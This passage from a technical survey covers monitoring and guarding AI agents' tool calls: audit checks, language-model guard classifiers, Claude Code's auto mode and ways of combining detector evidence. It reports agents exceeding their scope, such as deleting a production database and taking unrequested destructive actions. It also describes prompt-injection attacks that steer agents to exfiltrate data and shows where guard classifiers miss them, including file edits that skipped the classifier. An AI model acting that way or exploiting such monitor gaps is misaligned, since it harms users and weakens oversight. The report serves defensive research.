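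Shavit tested the system by replaying GPT-4o's recorded AgentDojo runs. To count as malicious, a call had to meet three conditions:

1. It used a function that the attacker's goal required.
2. It came after the agent had read the planted text.
3. The same call, with the same arguments, didn't occur when the agent did the task without an attack.

This procedure found at least one malicious call in 98.3% of successful attacks. Some labels are ambiguous because the user's task can require the same function as the attack.

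The main results cover 76 tasks that Shavit had not used during development. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 45.7% of attacked runs. The detection rates below are the share of those successful attacks in which the audit would have flagged the first harmful call, not counting lookups of the user's own data.

| What the audit checks | Detection rate | Benign tasks flagged | Likelihood ratio |
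|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 79% | 16.2% | 4.9 |
| Tools, with local reads exempt | 79% | 8.8% | 9.0 |
| Tools and arguments, with local reads exempt | 91% | 25.4% | 3.6 |
| Tools, arguments and order | 96% | 40.4% | 2.4 |
| Tools, arguments and order, with local reads exempt | 96% | 31.6% | 3.0 |

Each added check catches more attacks but makes a flag less informative. The tool list with local reads exempt has the highest ratio, well above the 2.4 that the replay study obtained from action classes on runs by the same model. The comparison is rough because the two studies count detections differently and because there are so few benign tasks that the 95% confidence interval for the 8.8% runs from 3.5% to 14.5%. Still, the comparison suggests that a tool's identity is much more informative when you know what the user asked for.

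The reasoning model modestly reduced false alarms. In a test with one plan per task, it cut the share of benign tasks flagged by the tool and argument checks from 27.6% to 21.1%. It cleared 7 of 28 flagged benign calls and none of 226 flagged harmful ones, adding about 3.6 seconds per call.

A simpler defence that comes with AgentDojo does almost as well as Shavit's tool and argument checks. It has a model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts, and it cut the attack success rate to 6.5% without reducing the number of tasks completed. Shavit's checks cut the rate to 4.3%, but that figure assumes the agent wouldn't find another route after a block. Shavit, who works at a security company, also ran a live pilot with GPT-5.2, but the agent ignored the planted instruction in all 20 runs, so the checks had no hijacking to stop. The results therefore apply to older, more easily hijacked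 agents.

They also apply mainly to one form of bypass, because every attack in the test is a planted instruction and AgentDojo has no tool that switches off a safeguard. An audit based on the request also can't detect a harmful request. In a separate test where another person took over the session, the audit did no better than chance because the new person's requests defined a new scope.

### When the request doesn't state its scope

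All of these tests need a scope to compare calls with, and people rarely provide one. Someone who writes "fix this bug" doesn't list the files that the agent may change or say whether it may delete a failing test. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) observes that agents therefore must infer the limits from context and can complete the task while causing damage that the user never agreed to.

Its benchmark has 500 scenarios, which produced about 7,500 runs. According to a summary in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated the authorized scope, but took them in 17.1% of runs when that statement was removed. Benchmarks that write the scope into the prompt may therefore make agents look much safer than they are with ordinary requests.

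One solution is to ask the user. A prompt tested in *OverAct* (2026) tells the agent to ask one clarifying question if it isn't clear which tools the request calls for. The guard can also ask. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a system that can allow, change, deny or defer a call, or seek approval for it. For example, if an agent tries to replace a credential at an unusual time and the request is ambiguous, the system defers the call until it has more information. AARM is a specification, so deferral still needs to be tested in practice.

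Asking users for approval is the most direct way to learn what they want, but it only works if there are few enough requests for users to consider each one carefully. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, say that a single coding task can trigger dozens of approval prompts. Yan's participants explicitly approved most of the overreach that went ahead under their standing rules.

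Inferring the scope avoids these interruptions, but the guard raises a false alarm if the inferred scope omits a permission the task needs, and it can miss a bypass if the scope includes one the user never meant to give. Shavit's plans covered every call in only 84.9% of benign runs, and 61.2% of their steps left the arguments unrestricted. *CAPMAS* (2026) reports better results: its model picked exactly the right set of tools from a catalogue of 3,176 for about 91% of requests. Those requests were synthetic, however, and real ones may be vaguer. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports that both kinds of error were frequent in a benchmark of coding agents.

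Users could check an inferred scope before the agent starts, if they could understand it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this as an unsolved problem, because a description simple enough for most people to check may be too imprecise for software to enforce. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) derives permissions from a written task, but it assumes the task is unambiguous and the user reviews it carefully, which excludes the hardest cases.

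The third solution is to fix the scope in advance. Of the 21 production systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders or network addresses. Software can enforce a rule like "read only inside this project" without interpreting the request. But the same boundary applies to every task, so it has to be wide enough for all of them. It also tends to grow, because each click on "always allow" adds a permission and nothing removes it. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute the incident to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production during a development task.

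Fixed rules work well for detecting disabled protections and skipped checks, because the requirements for protections and checks seldom change with the task. For example, a production deployment needs a passed check whether the user asked for a new feature or a spelling correction. Whether a call exceeds its scope depends on the request, so a guard has to infer the limits. It can limit its questions to flagged calls that would be hard to undo.

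## Language-model guards and what they are shown

Fixed rules can compare a call with a recorded scope or approval, but they can't determine what a user meant by "clean up the old files". A language model can attempt this. The simplest way to give it metadata is to put everything in one prompt: the user's request, the tool specifications, the history of the run and the proposed call. The model then returns a verdict. This needs no separate system for the metadata, but the guard can use only the facts in the prompt, and it has to find them among text that an attacker may have written.

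### The guard's input and output

Zheng and colleagues define the task of their guard, StepGuard, as

$$(\hat{Y}, \hat{B}, \hat{R}, \hat{S}) = G_\theta(X)$$

where $G_\theta$ is the guard model and $X$ is the material it reads. For a check before a call runs,

$$X = (u, T, H_t, a_t)$$

These are the request, the tool specifications, the history and the proposed call, as in Mou and colleagues' formula. The example below shows the four outputs with their symbols.

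Suppose a user asks an agent to accept the cheapest of three roofing quotes in her inbox, and one of the emails contains a planted instruction to send her contact list to the sender. A correct guard would give these answers for two possible next calls:

| | Accepting the cheapest quote | Sending the contact list |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `send_email` | `send_email` |
| Verdict $\hat{Y}$ | Safe | Unsafe |
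| Risk source present $\hat{B}$ | Yes | Yes |
| Type of source $\hat{R}$ | Planted instruction | Planted instruction |
| Unsafe step $\hat{S}$ | None | The proposed call |

Both calls use the same tool to write to an outsider, so a rule about action classes would treat them alike. The guard can distinguish them because it also reads the request and the message. It still can't determine who controls an email address unless the history or a tool specification includes this.

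### Guards trained on tool calls

Mou and colleagues built TS-Guard from Qwen2.5-7B. It writes a short analysis and then answers three questions in order: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack in the history, and whether the call is safe. Mou and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 2,193 labelled steps, with the reward

$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\mathbf{1}[\hat{h} \neq h] + \mathbf{1}[\hat{v} \neq v] + \mathbf{1}[\hat{y} \neq y]\right)$$

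where $h$, $v$ and $y$ are the correct answers to the three questions and each wrong answer costs a third of the reward.

They tested it on steps from AgentHarm, which focuses on harmful requests, Agent Security Bench (ASB), which includes harmful tools and planted instructions, and AgentDojo. The paper reports detection rates and accuracy. The false-positive rates below are calculated from those figures and the number of steps of each kind. Controversial steps count as unsafe.

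| Guard | AgentHarm: detected / false positives | ASB: detected / false positives | AgentDojo: detected / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 97.0% / 46% | 93.9% / 4% | 89.5% / 7% |
| GPT-4o | 96.2% / 78% | 60.1% / 29% | 100% / 62% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81.3% / 18% | 15.5% / 8% | 21.9% / 4% |

TS-Guard has a likelihood ratio of about 12 on AgentDojo, compared with 1.6 for GPT-4o, which caught every unsafe step but also flagged most of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues found the same pattern in several models and concluded that a planted instruction in the history was enough to trigger a flag, even if the agent had ignored it.

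Llama Guard 3, which was designed to moderate conversations, did well only on AgentHarm, where the user's words often reveal the harm. Its likelihood ratio there was 4.5, better than TS-Guard's 2.1. TS-Guard's ASB result may somewhat overstate its performance, because it was trained on data from three of ASB's ten domains and tested on the other seven.

The guard's explanation also helped the agent. When a GPT-4o agent received TS-Guard's full output and could revise its plan, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 56.2% to 1.2%, and completion of the user's own tasks under attack rose from 26.9% to 42.8%. Ending the run at the first flag gave similar protection, but completion fell to 20.8%. In a test on ASB with another agent, the attack success rate was 26.0% when the agent received only the safety rating and 7.0% when it received the full output.

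Training a guard on synthetic runs creates another problem. If most of the harmful examples use `send_email`, the guard may learn to distrust the tool itself. Zheng and colleagues designed their training data to prevent this. Their generator, StepGen, produces runs in groups of four:

1. In the first run, the agent takes an unsafe action at a chosen step.
2. The second has the same history up to that step, but the agent declines the action.
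3. The third also has the same history, but the agent recognizes the risk and finishes the task another way.
4. The fourth is an ordinary task that uses the same tools with no attack.

The first three runs teach the guard to judge the action separately from its context, and the fourth shows it legitimate uses of the same tools.

StepGuard has 4 billion parameters, fewer than TS-Guard. Zheng and colleagues first trained it on 3,000 examples, but it was then much less accurate on safe cases than on unsafe ones. They next used reinforcement learning that gave more weight to whichever class the guard was judging less accurately at the time. This left an accuracy gap of 8.0 percentage points between the two classes, compared with 13.0 under ordinary reinforcement learning.

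StepGuard classified the AgentDojo steps in Mou and colleagues' benchmark with 95.7% accuracy and an F1 score of 93.0. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct. If the test used all 1,220 steps, these figures imply a detection rate of at least 97% and a false-positive rate of 5% to 6%. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, reached 93.9% accuracy on the same benchmark. On the AgentHarm steps, StepGuard's accuracy was 73.8%, lower than Llama Guard 3's 82.2%.

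Zheng and colleagues also used StepGuard to protect a live agent built on a Qwen3.6 model. Across AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn, StepGuard reduced the average attack success rate by 77.3% and task completion by 2.8 percentage points.

None of these results shows how much the metadata helps. Mou and colleagues compared training methods, rewards and kinds of feedback, while Zheng and colleagues' ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) examined the training data and the balancing method. Neither group measured how much less the guard would detect without the tool specifications or the history.

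### Reading structured traces

A tool call consists mostly of named fields, but many safety classifiers were trained on ordinary sentences. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, tested whether such classifiers can judge a run in progress. They took correct runs from a tool-use benchmark and introduced one fault into each with a controlled edit. For example, an edit might add an unneeded credential field to a weather tool, so that the agent's next call leaks a key. They cut off each edited run at the fault and used the unedited runs as benign cases.

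The benchmark has 12 types of fault, with about 90 traces of each. Some faults are attacks or leaks, and others are operational errors, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Chen and colleagues tested 13 general models and 7 specialized guards. The table shows some results from the first of two yes-or-no tests.

| Model | Type | Faulty traces flagged | Benign traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
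| Llama3-8B | Specialized guard | 13.6% | 2.5% |
| Granite3.3-8B | Specialized guard | 7.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Specialized guard | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 52.6% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General model | 73.1% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | General model | 92.1% | 83.0% |

(The detection rates are averages of the paper's scores for the 12 fault types. They differ from its own summary column, which appears to include the benign traces.)

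The specialized guards flagged almost nothing, while the general models flagged a large share of all cases. GPT-5 mini's likelihood ratio is only 1.1. The guards' low scores are partly a matter of definition, since they are trained to find harmful content and a missing data type isn't harmful content. But they also missed most of the leaks and attacks. Zheng and colleagues found a similar weakness on R-Judge, where Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3-Guard had accuracies of about 48.4% and 50.4%, roughly the same as guessing.

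Across the models, benchmark performance correlated at 0.79 with scores on tests of handling structured data, and almost not at all with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training). Chen and colleagues conclude that the ability to parse structured data matters more than safety training. That is plausible, but a correlation across at most 20 models can't establish the cause.

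Chen and colleagues also conclude that general models consistently outperform specialized guards. The yes-or-no results don't clearly support this, because the general models tend to flag benign traces while the specialized guards tend to miss faults. When Qwen3-14B, a general model, was asked to choose among broad risk categories instead of answering yes or no, the share of benign traces it flagged fell from 85.5% to 16.0%, and it still classified about 83% of the faults correctly. Gemini 3 Flash improved only slightly on benign traces, so changing the question doesn't help every general model this much.

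Detection also improved in the later steps of long runs. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the models had more of the agent's behaviour to go on and relied less on the tool definitions. This is some evidence that history helps, although a more direct test would give a guard the same step with and without its history.

### Which calls reach auto mode's classifier

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented guard of this kind in everyday use. Anthropic doesn't send every call to the language model. Ordinary code first sorts calls by tool and, for file changes, by location:

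| Kind of call | Examples | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in tools that can't change anything | Reading files, searching text, navigating code | Allow |
| File changes inside the project | Writing or editing source code | Allow |
| Everything else | Shell commands, web fetches, outside tools, starting another agent, file changes outside the project | Ask the classifier |

The second row saves time on routine programming. Anthropic justifies it by saying that developers can review such edits later through version control, which records each change to a project's files.

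A user's own rules can also let a call skip the classifier, such as a rule that always allows a code formatter. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had a standing rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, because such a rule would exempt the most dangerous commands from review.

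### What the classifier reads

For the remaining calls, the classifier reads much less of the trace than TS-Guard does.

| Part of the trace | TS-Guard | Auto mode's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Proposed call and earlier calls | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's own text | Yes | No |
| Results returned by tools | Yes | No |

Anthropic removes the agent's text because the agent might argue for a bad action, for instance by claiming the user had already approved it. It also removes the descriptions the agent attaches to its calls, leaving only the part that will run. It withholds tool results because prompt injections arrive through them. An injection can still hijack the agent, but it can't reach the classifier directly. If the agent reads a planted instruction to post a file of passwords to an outside site, the classifier can block the upload without having seen the instruction.

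Anthropic compared this selection with two others. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's own account more influence. Showing only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly requested. These comparisons are the most direct evidence here on what a guard should read, but Anthropic gives no figures for them. It also added the agent's text and the tool results together, so the effect of each is unknown.

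The classifier's prompt also describes the user's environment, listing the code repositories, web domains and storage that count as internal. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the agent is working in. It can use the list to check whether a destination belongs to the user's organization.

Choosing the classifier's input is harder when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instructions appear as user messages in the second agent's trace, so a classifier that read only that trace would treat any delegated task as authorized. Auto mode therefore also checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the original user's request is still visible. It checks the second agent's actions again when the results come back, in case something that agent read has hijacked it.

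### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic's first evaluation used three sets of actions. The figures are for the whole classifier, which makes a quick first decision on each call and reasons about the call only if that decision is to block it.

| Test set | Number of actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | 0.4% blocked |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed |
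| Synthetic exfiltration attempts | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

Dividing the 83% detection rate on overeager actions by the 0.4% false-positive rate gives a likelihood ratio of about 200, far higher than those of the fixed rules in earlier sections. But the harmful and ordinary actions came from different samples, and Anthropic's employees may not be typical users. The 17% miss rate is also imprecise because it is based on only 9 misses, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure.

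In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By November, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The August announcement included several new comparisons, mostly between auto mode and people who approve each action themselves.

In one study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

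The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this study.

Anthropic then examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the sessions. Auto mode was optional at the time, so some of the difference may come from who chose it and what they used it for.

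Trajectory Labs, an outside company, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The test gives better evidence about the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer. Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older Claude model, and Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation before accepting that auto mode had solved prompt injection.

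### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. The requests ask an agent to remove old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each test environment contains items that the user is entitled to change alongside similar ones that belong to someone else, and a fixed policy determines which is which. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something.

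| Actions | Unauthorized actions missed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 checked by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

On the actions it checked, the classifier had a detection rate of 29.7% and a false-positive rate of 31.9%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.93. A block in this test was therefore not evidence that an action was unauthorized.

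Ji and colleagues stress that their miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, while Anthropic collected mistakes from ordinary work. Their tasks were synthetic, and they ran each request once. Agents sometimes retried blocked commands one at a time, which inflated the number of false alarms. A language model judged the actions, although a human checker agreed with it in 44 of 50 sampled cases. The test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic's August changes.

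The last row of the table has a different cause. The classifier never received these 93 actions (36.8% of the total) because auto mode allows file edits inside the project. When the expected command wasn't available, agents sometimes edited a project file to get the same effect, but they weren't trying to avoid the guard. In most software projects, an edit changes only code that someone can review later, but some project files in the test environments controlled things outside the code. Sorting calls by tool and folder works only if the tool and folder indicate what the call can affect.

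The overall benefit was small. Agents completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. The classifier blocked more actions when the targets were in a high-impact environment, but the increase was at least as large for authorized actions as for unauthorized ones. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation in such cases instead of blocking the action.

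### The cost of withholding text

Part of the difficulty in that test comes from what the classifier can't read. Suppose two users each ask an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent looks up the running jobs before choosing one:

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Cancel my job | Cancel my job |
| First call | List the running jobs | List the running jobs |
| Result, withheld from the classifier | Job 31 belongs to the user | Job 31 belongs to a colleague |
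| Second call | Cancel job 31 | Cancel job 31 |

The classifier receives identical input in both sessions, so it has to treat the two cancellations alike. Anthropic's policy is to block such a call because the user never named the job. This prevents the harm in the second session but causes a false alarm in the first. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

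Showing the classifier the full result would supply the missing fact, but it would also expose the classifier to any text an outsider had placed there. Mou and colleagues' results suggest a second drawback, since several of the guards that read tool results flagged harmless calls merely because an injection was present.

The harness can avoid much of this problem by looking up a specific fact itself and giving the classifier only the answer. Anthropic has since added several such lookups. Before the agent publishes code, auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unfinished work, the classifier receives the current state of the repository, which shows what would be lost.

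Anthropic made these additions while working with Apollo Research, a safety company that wrote synthetic attacks against the classifier. After the changes, the miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had no access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic describes the extra context as the main change but not the only one, so the improvement can't all be credited to metadata. The announcement gives no before-and-after false-positive rate.

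Some facts don't appear anywhere in the trace, even in the withheld parts. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode, running with a substitute classifier model, allowed a command that the user had requested. One command ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database update that also deleted three tables. In both cases, neither the request nor the command revealed the damage.

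The paper's own system, CAPER, uses a sandbox (an isolated environment) to find out what a command does, and gives the approving model a short report of the effects. In the first case, the report showed that a comment had replaced the source code. In the second, it showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. CAPER blocked both commands, and its reasons led the agent to a safe way of finishing each task.

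These reports have a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record of what happened in the sandbox. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as for a model without the report, and the cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. However, a sandbox can't reproduce everything. It can show that a command would send an email, but deciding whether the recipient should have the contents still requires the user's request and the labels on the data.

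## Combining metadata and text in one decision

When a guard puts metadata in a prompt, a language model has to weigh it against the rest of the prompt. A guard can instead evaluate the metadata and the text separately and combine the results by a fixed procedure. It can add up the evidence from separate detectors, use one model trained on all the features, or decide in stages, running a slow check only on the calls that a fast check couldn't classify.

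Combining metadata and text helps because either can be weak alone. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guard that flags an agent's output if its wording resembles an adopted instruction. The guard missed 8 of the 19 outputs that affected a later action and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. The false alarms included all 30 completed replies in which the agent legitimately quoted text or filled in a template. A record of what the user had asked for might have cleared those replies. The replay study's action classes did little better on AgentDojo, with a ratio of 2.4.

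### Adding evidence from separate detectors

The inputs to this design are the answers of several detectors, and the output is a probability of harm. If $H$ means that a call is harmful, $B$ that it is benign, and $e_i$ is the answer of detector $i$, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid e_1, \dots, e_n)}{P(B \mid e_1, \dots, e_n)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(B)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(e_i \mid H)}{P(e_i \mid B)}$$

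The left side is the odds of harm after seeing the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand, and each of the others is one detector's likelihood ratio.

Suppose an agent proposes to upload a file, and a guard has three detectors with these invented error rates:

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Ratio if it flags | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
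| Text classifier | 80% | 4% | 20 | 0.21 |
| Unknown destination | 60% | 4% | 15 | 0.42 |
| Sensitive data type | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.56 |

If one call in a thousand is harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 999. When all three detectors flag the upload, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{999} \times 20 \times 15 \times 5 = \frac{1500}{999} \approx 1.5$$

which is a 60% probability of harm. The text classifier's flag alone would have given only 2%.

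A detector that doesn't flag the call also provides evidence. If the upload goes to a known host, the destination's ratio is 0.42 instead of 15, and the probability of harm drops from 60% to 4%. *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design* (2026) gives the same calculation for yes-or-no detectors in general and adds a rule for acting on the result. Applied to a guard, the rule is to block the call if the odds of harm exceed the loss from a needless block divided by the loss from a missed harm. If a missed leak is 20 times as bad as a needless block, the threshold is odds of 1/20, or a probability of about 5%. The guard would then block the upload to the unknown host and allow the one to the known host.

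The probability of harm also depends on the prior odds, which an operator can only estimate. If one call in ten thousand is harmful, the same three flags give a probability of 13%.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each detector adds or subtracts a fixed amount of evidence. *FIBER* (2026) detects machine-written text this way, adding the evidence from one detector's score to the evidence from the pattern of outputs from several others. Its software can also give a source more or less weight. A detector whose ratio is close to 1 adds almost nothing, so structural checks contribute little on records like R-Judge's, where most of the harm is in the meaning of the text.

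### When the detectors overlap

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the detectors are conditionally independent. This means that among harmful calls, knowing that one detector flagged a call doesn't change the chance that another flagged it too, and the same is true among benign calls.

That assumption often fails. Suppose the text classifier in the example can read the hostname, and half of its false alarms occur on calls to unfamiliar hosts, which the destination check flags too. Both detectors then flag 2% of benign calls, whereas independent detectors would both flag only 4% of 4%, or 0.16%. If they remain independent on harmful calls, both flag 80% of 60%, or 48%. The ratio for the pair is therefore

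$$\frac{0.48}{0.02} = 24$$

and not 300. With the data type's ratio of 5, the odds are 120 to 999, and the probability of harm is 11%. A guard that multiplied all three ratios would still report 60%.

In the replay study, two rules overlapped on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The rule that flags any payment had a likelihood ratio of 1.80, and the rule that flags payments to unknown payees had a ratio of 2.92. Every run that breaks the payee rule also breaks the payment rule, so the two flags together have a combined ratio of only 2.92. Multiplying the two ratios would give 5.3, which is too high.

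An operator can correct for overlap by measuring how the detectors behave together. *LogCDM* (2026), which looks for anomalies in software logs, gives the best weights for detectors that return scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution in each class, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and with averages $\mu_1$ for harmful cases and $\mu_0$ for benign ones, the weights are

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

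For two equally informative scores with equal variances and a correlation of $\rho$, each weight is $1/(1+\rho)$ times its value for uncorrelated scores. As $\rho$ approaches 1, each weight falls to half that value, so two copies of the same evidence count once. Logistic regression can learn such weights from labelled examples. The paper presents the formula as a way to interpret learned weights, since real scores may not follow a normal distribution.

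### Training one model on all the features

A joint model learns how the signals overlap. The simplest kind is a classifier trained on a single list of all the features. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 agent sessions at two levels. Their combined list has 86 features, 29 calculated from the request, the tool definitions and the transcript, and 57 from the system calls (requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file).

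System calls can reveal harm that doesn't appear in the transcript. In one scenario, a tampered tool does the work the user wanted but also reads a credentials file and sends the contents to an attacker. Across ten detectors, combining system-call and transcript features generally distinguished attacks better than using either set alone, and each set was weak on some attacks that the other caught. The detectors also worked on kinds of attack absent from their training data.

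However, the labels may favour the system-call features. King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if a rule found signs of the attack's effect, and some of those rules check the same system calls that the detectors use.

#### Gated fusion

A model can also learn to vary how much it relies on each kind of evidence. Iyer (2026), in *Structural Representations for Cross-Attack Generalization in AI Agent Threat Detection*, turns each trace into two sequences of tokens, one "conversational" and one "structural". Two small neural networks convert the sequences into lists of numbers, $h_{\text{conv}}$ and $h_{\text{struct}}$. A gate then calculates

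$$g = \sigma\left(W_g[h_{\text{conv}}; h_{\text{struct}}] + b_g\right)$$

$$h_{\text{fused}} = g \odot h_{\text{conv}} + (1 - g) \odot h_{\text{struct}}$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps every value of $g$ between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists item by item. The model learns $W_g$ and $b_g$ during training. If one item of $g$ is 0.9, the matching conversational value is 0.5 and the structural value is −0.3, then the fused value is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times (-0.3) = 0.42$. A final classifier turns the fused list into a score for the trace. Because the gate $g$ depends on the trace, the model can use mostly conversational evidence for one trace and mostly structural evidence for another.

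Iyer tested this on 2,500 synthetic traces, half of them malicious. For each kind of attack, Iyer trained the detectors without any examples of it and then measured how well they recognized it. The table gives ROC-AUC values.

| Attack absent from training | Structural | Conversational | Gated fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Hijacking of tools | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
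| Prompt injection | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Social engineering | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Uncategorized attacks | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| None (all kinds seen in training) | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Combining text and structural features worked better than using either alone for social engineering and slightly better for prompt injection. On exfiltration, however, adding text to the structural features lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.85 to 0.62. One possible reason is that the gate learned from other kinds of attack how to weight the two kinds of features. But the combined model also did worse than structural features alone on attacks it had seen in training, so this can't be the whole explanation.

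The results don't cleanly compare text with metadata, because 14 of the 26 tokens in the conversational vocabulary are metadata by this report's definitions. Eight of these represent types of tool, and six represent patterns in the arguments, such as an external recipient or a sensitive field. The structural vocabulary has only nine tokens, which record that a message, tool call, result or error occurred, but not the tool's name or the destination.

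This makes the structural result on exfiltration hard to interpret. Uploading a file to the company's storage and uploading it to a stranger's host would produce the same structural sequence, so these features could not distinguish them. The score of 0.85 probably means the synthetic attacks differed structurally from the benign traces, perhaps by having more steps. Real attackers could avoid these differences, and Iyer acknowledges that they may be able to imitate benign patterns.

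#### Text and metadata on the same sessions

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) separates metadata from content more cleanly. The metadata consists of each tool's name, the length of its response and a number computed from its arguments that doesn't reflect their meaning. The content features are numerical representations of the meaning of the arguments and responses. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones.

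In Zavrak's experiment, the same kind of neural network reached a ROC-AUC of 0.640 on metadata and 0.917 on content. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.975 on content. Zavrak defines a feature set that combines metadata and content but doesn't report a result for it, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding metadata would have improved the content model.

How Zavrak divided the data strongly affected the metadata score. In a random division, the same tasks can appear in both training and testing, so a model can learn which tools go with which tasks. This raised one metadata model's score from 0.640 to 0.898, while the corresponding content model improved less, from 0.891 to 0.992. A test of a metadata guard should therefore use tasks that aren't in the guard's training data.

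The poor metadata result applies to a very limited kind of metadata. Zavrak's features don't identify who owns a destination, what the user authorized or where an argument came from. Most of the attacks also changed the content of arguments and responses, which is exactly what the content features measure. (All of the attacked sessions came from one language model, while the benign ones came from eight, so the content model may have partly learned that model's style.)

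The content model did worst when the attack changed only a tool's input. It caught 36.8% of those 57 cases, compared with 86.9% of the cases where both inputs and outputs had changed. Replacing one file path or identifier barely alters the meaning of the text, but a check on the destination or provenance might catch it, so the content model and metadata checks are worth testing together.

A combined score can also be high because one component has access to the answer. In one experiment in *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026), a combined monitor reached a ROC-AUC of 0.989. The experiment counted an action as unsafe if it used a tool from a certain list, and one of the monitor's components took the name of the called tool as input. That component was perfect by itself, so the combined score is little evidence that the others were useful.

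Most of these joint models also classify finished sessions. King et al. and Zavrak designed their detectors for audits, and Iyer's traces include the final response. None of the three studies measures how well a joint model would work before a tool call runs, when the guard has less information.

### Deciding in stages

A staged guard starts with a fast check that can allow a call, block it or pass it to a slower check, such as a language model.

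In the strictest version, the second check sees only the calls that the first one flags, and the guard blocks a call only if both agree. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of automated security testing, gives an example in which 5% of cases are positive. The first check has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, so only 14% of its flags are correct. The second has a detection rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and after both checks 57% of the remaining flags are correct. But the overall detection rate falls to 76.5%, because both checks must flag a real case.

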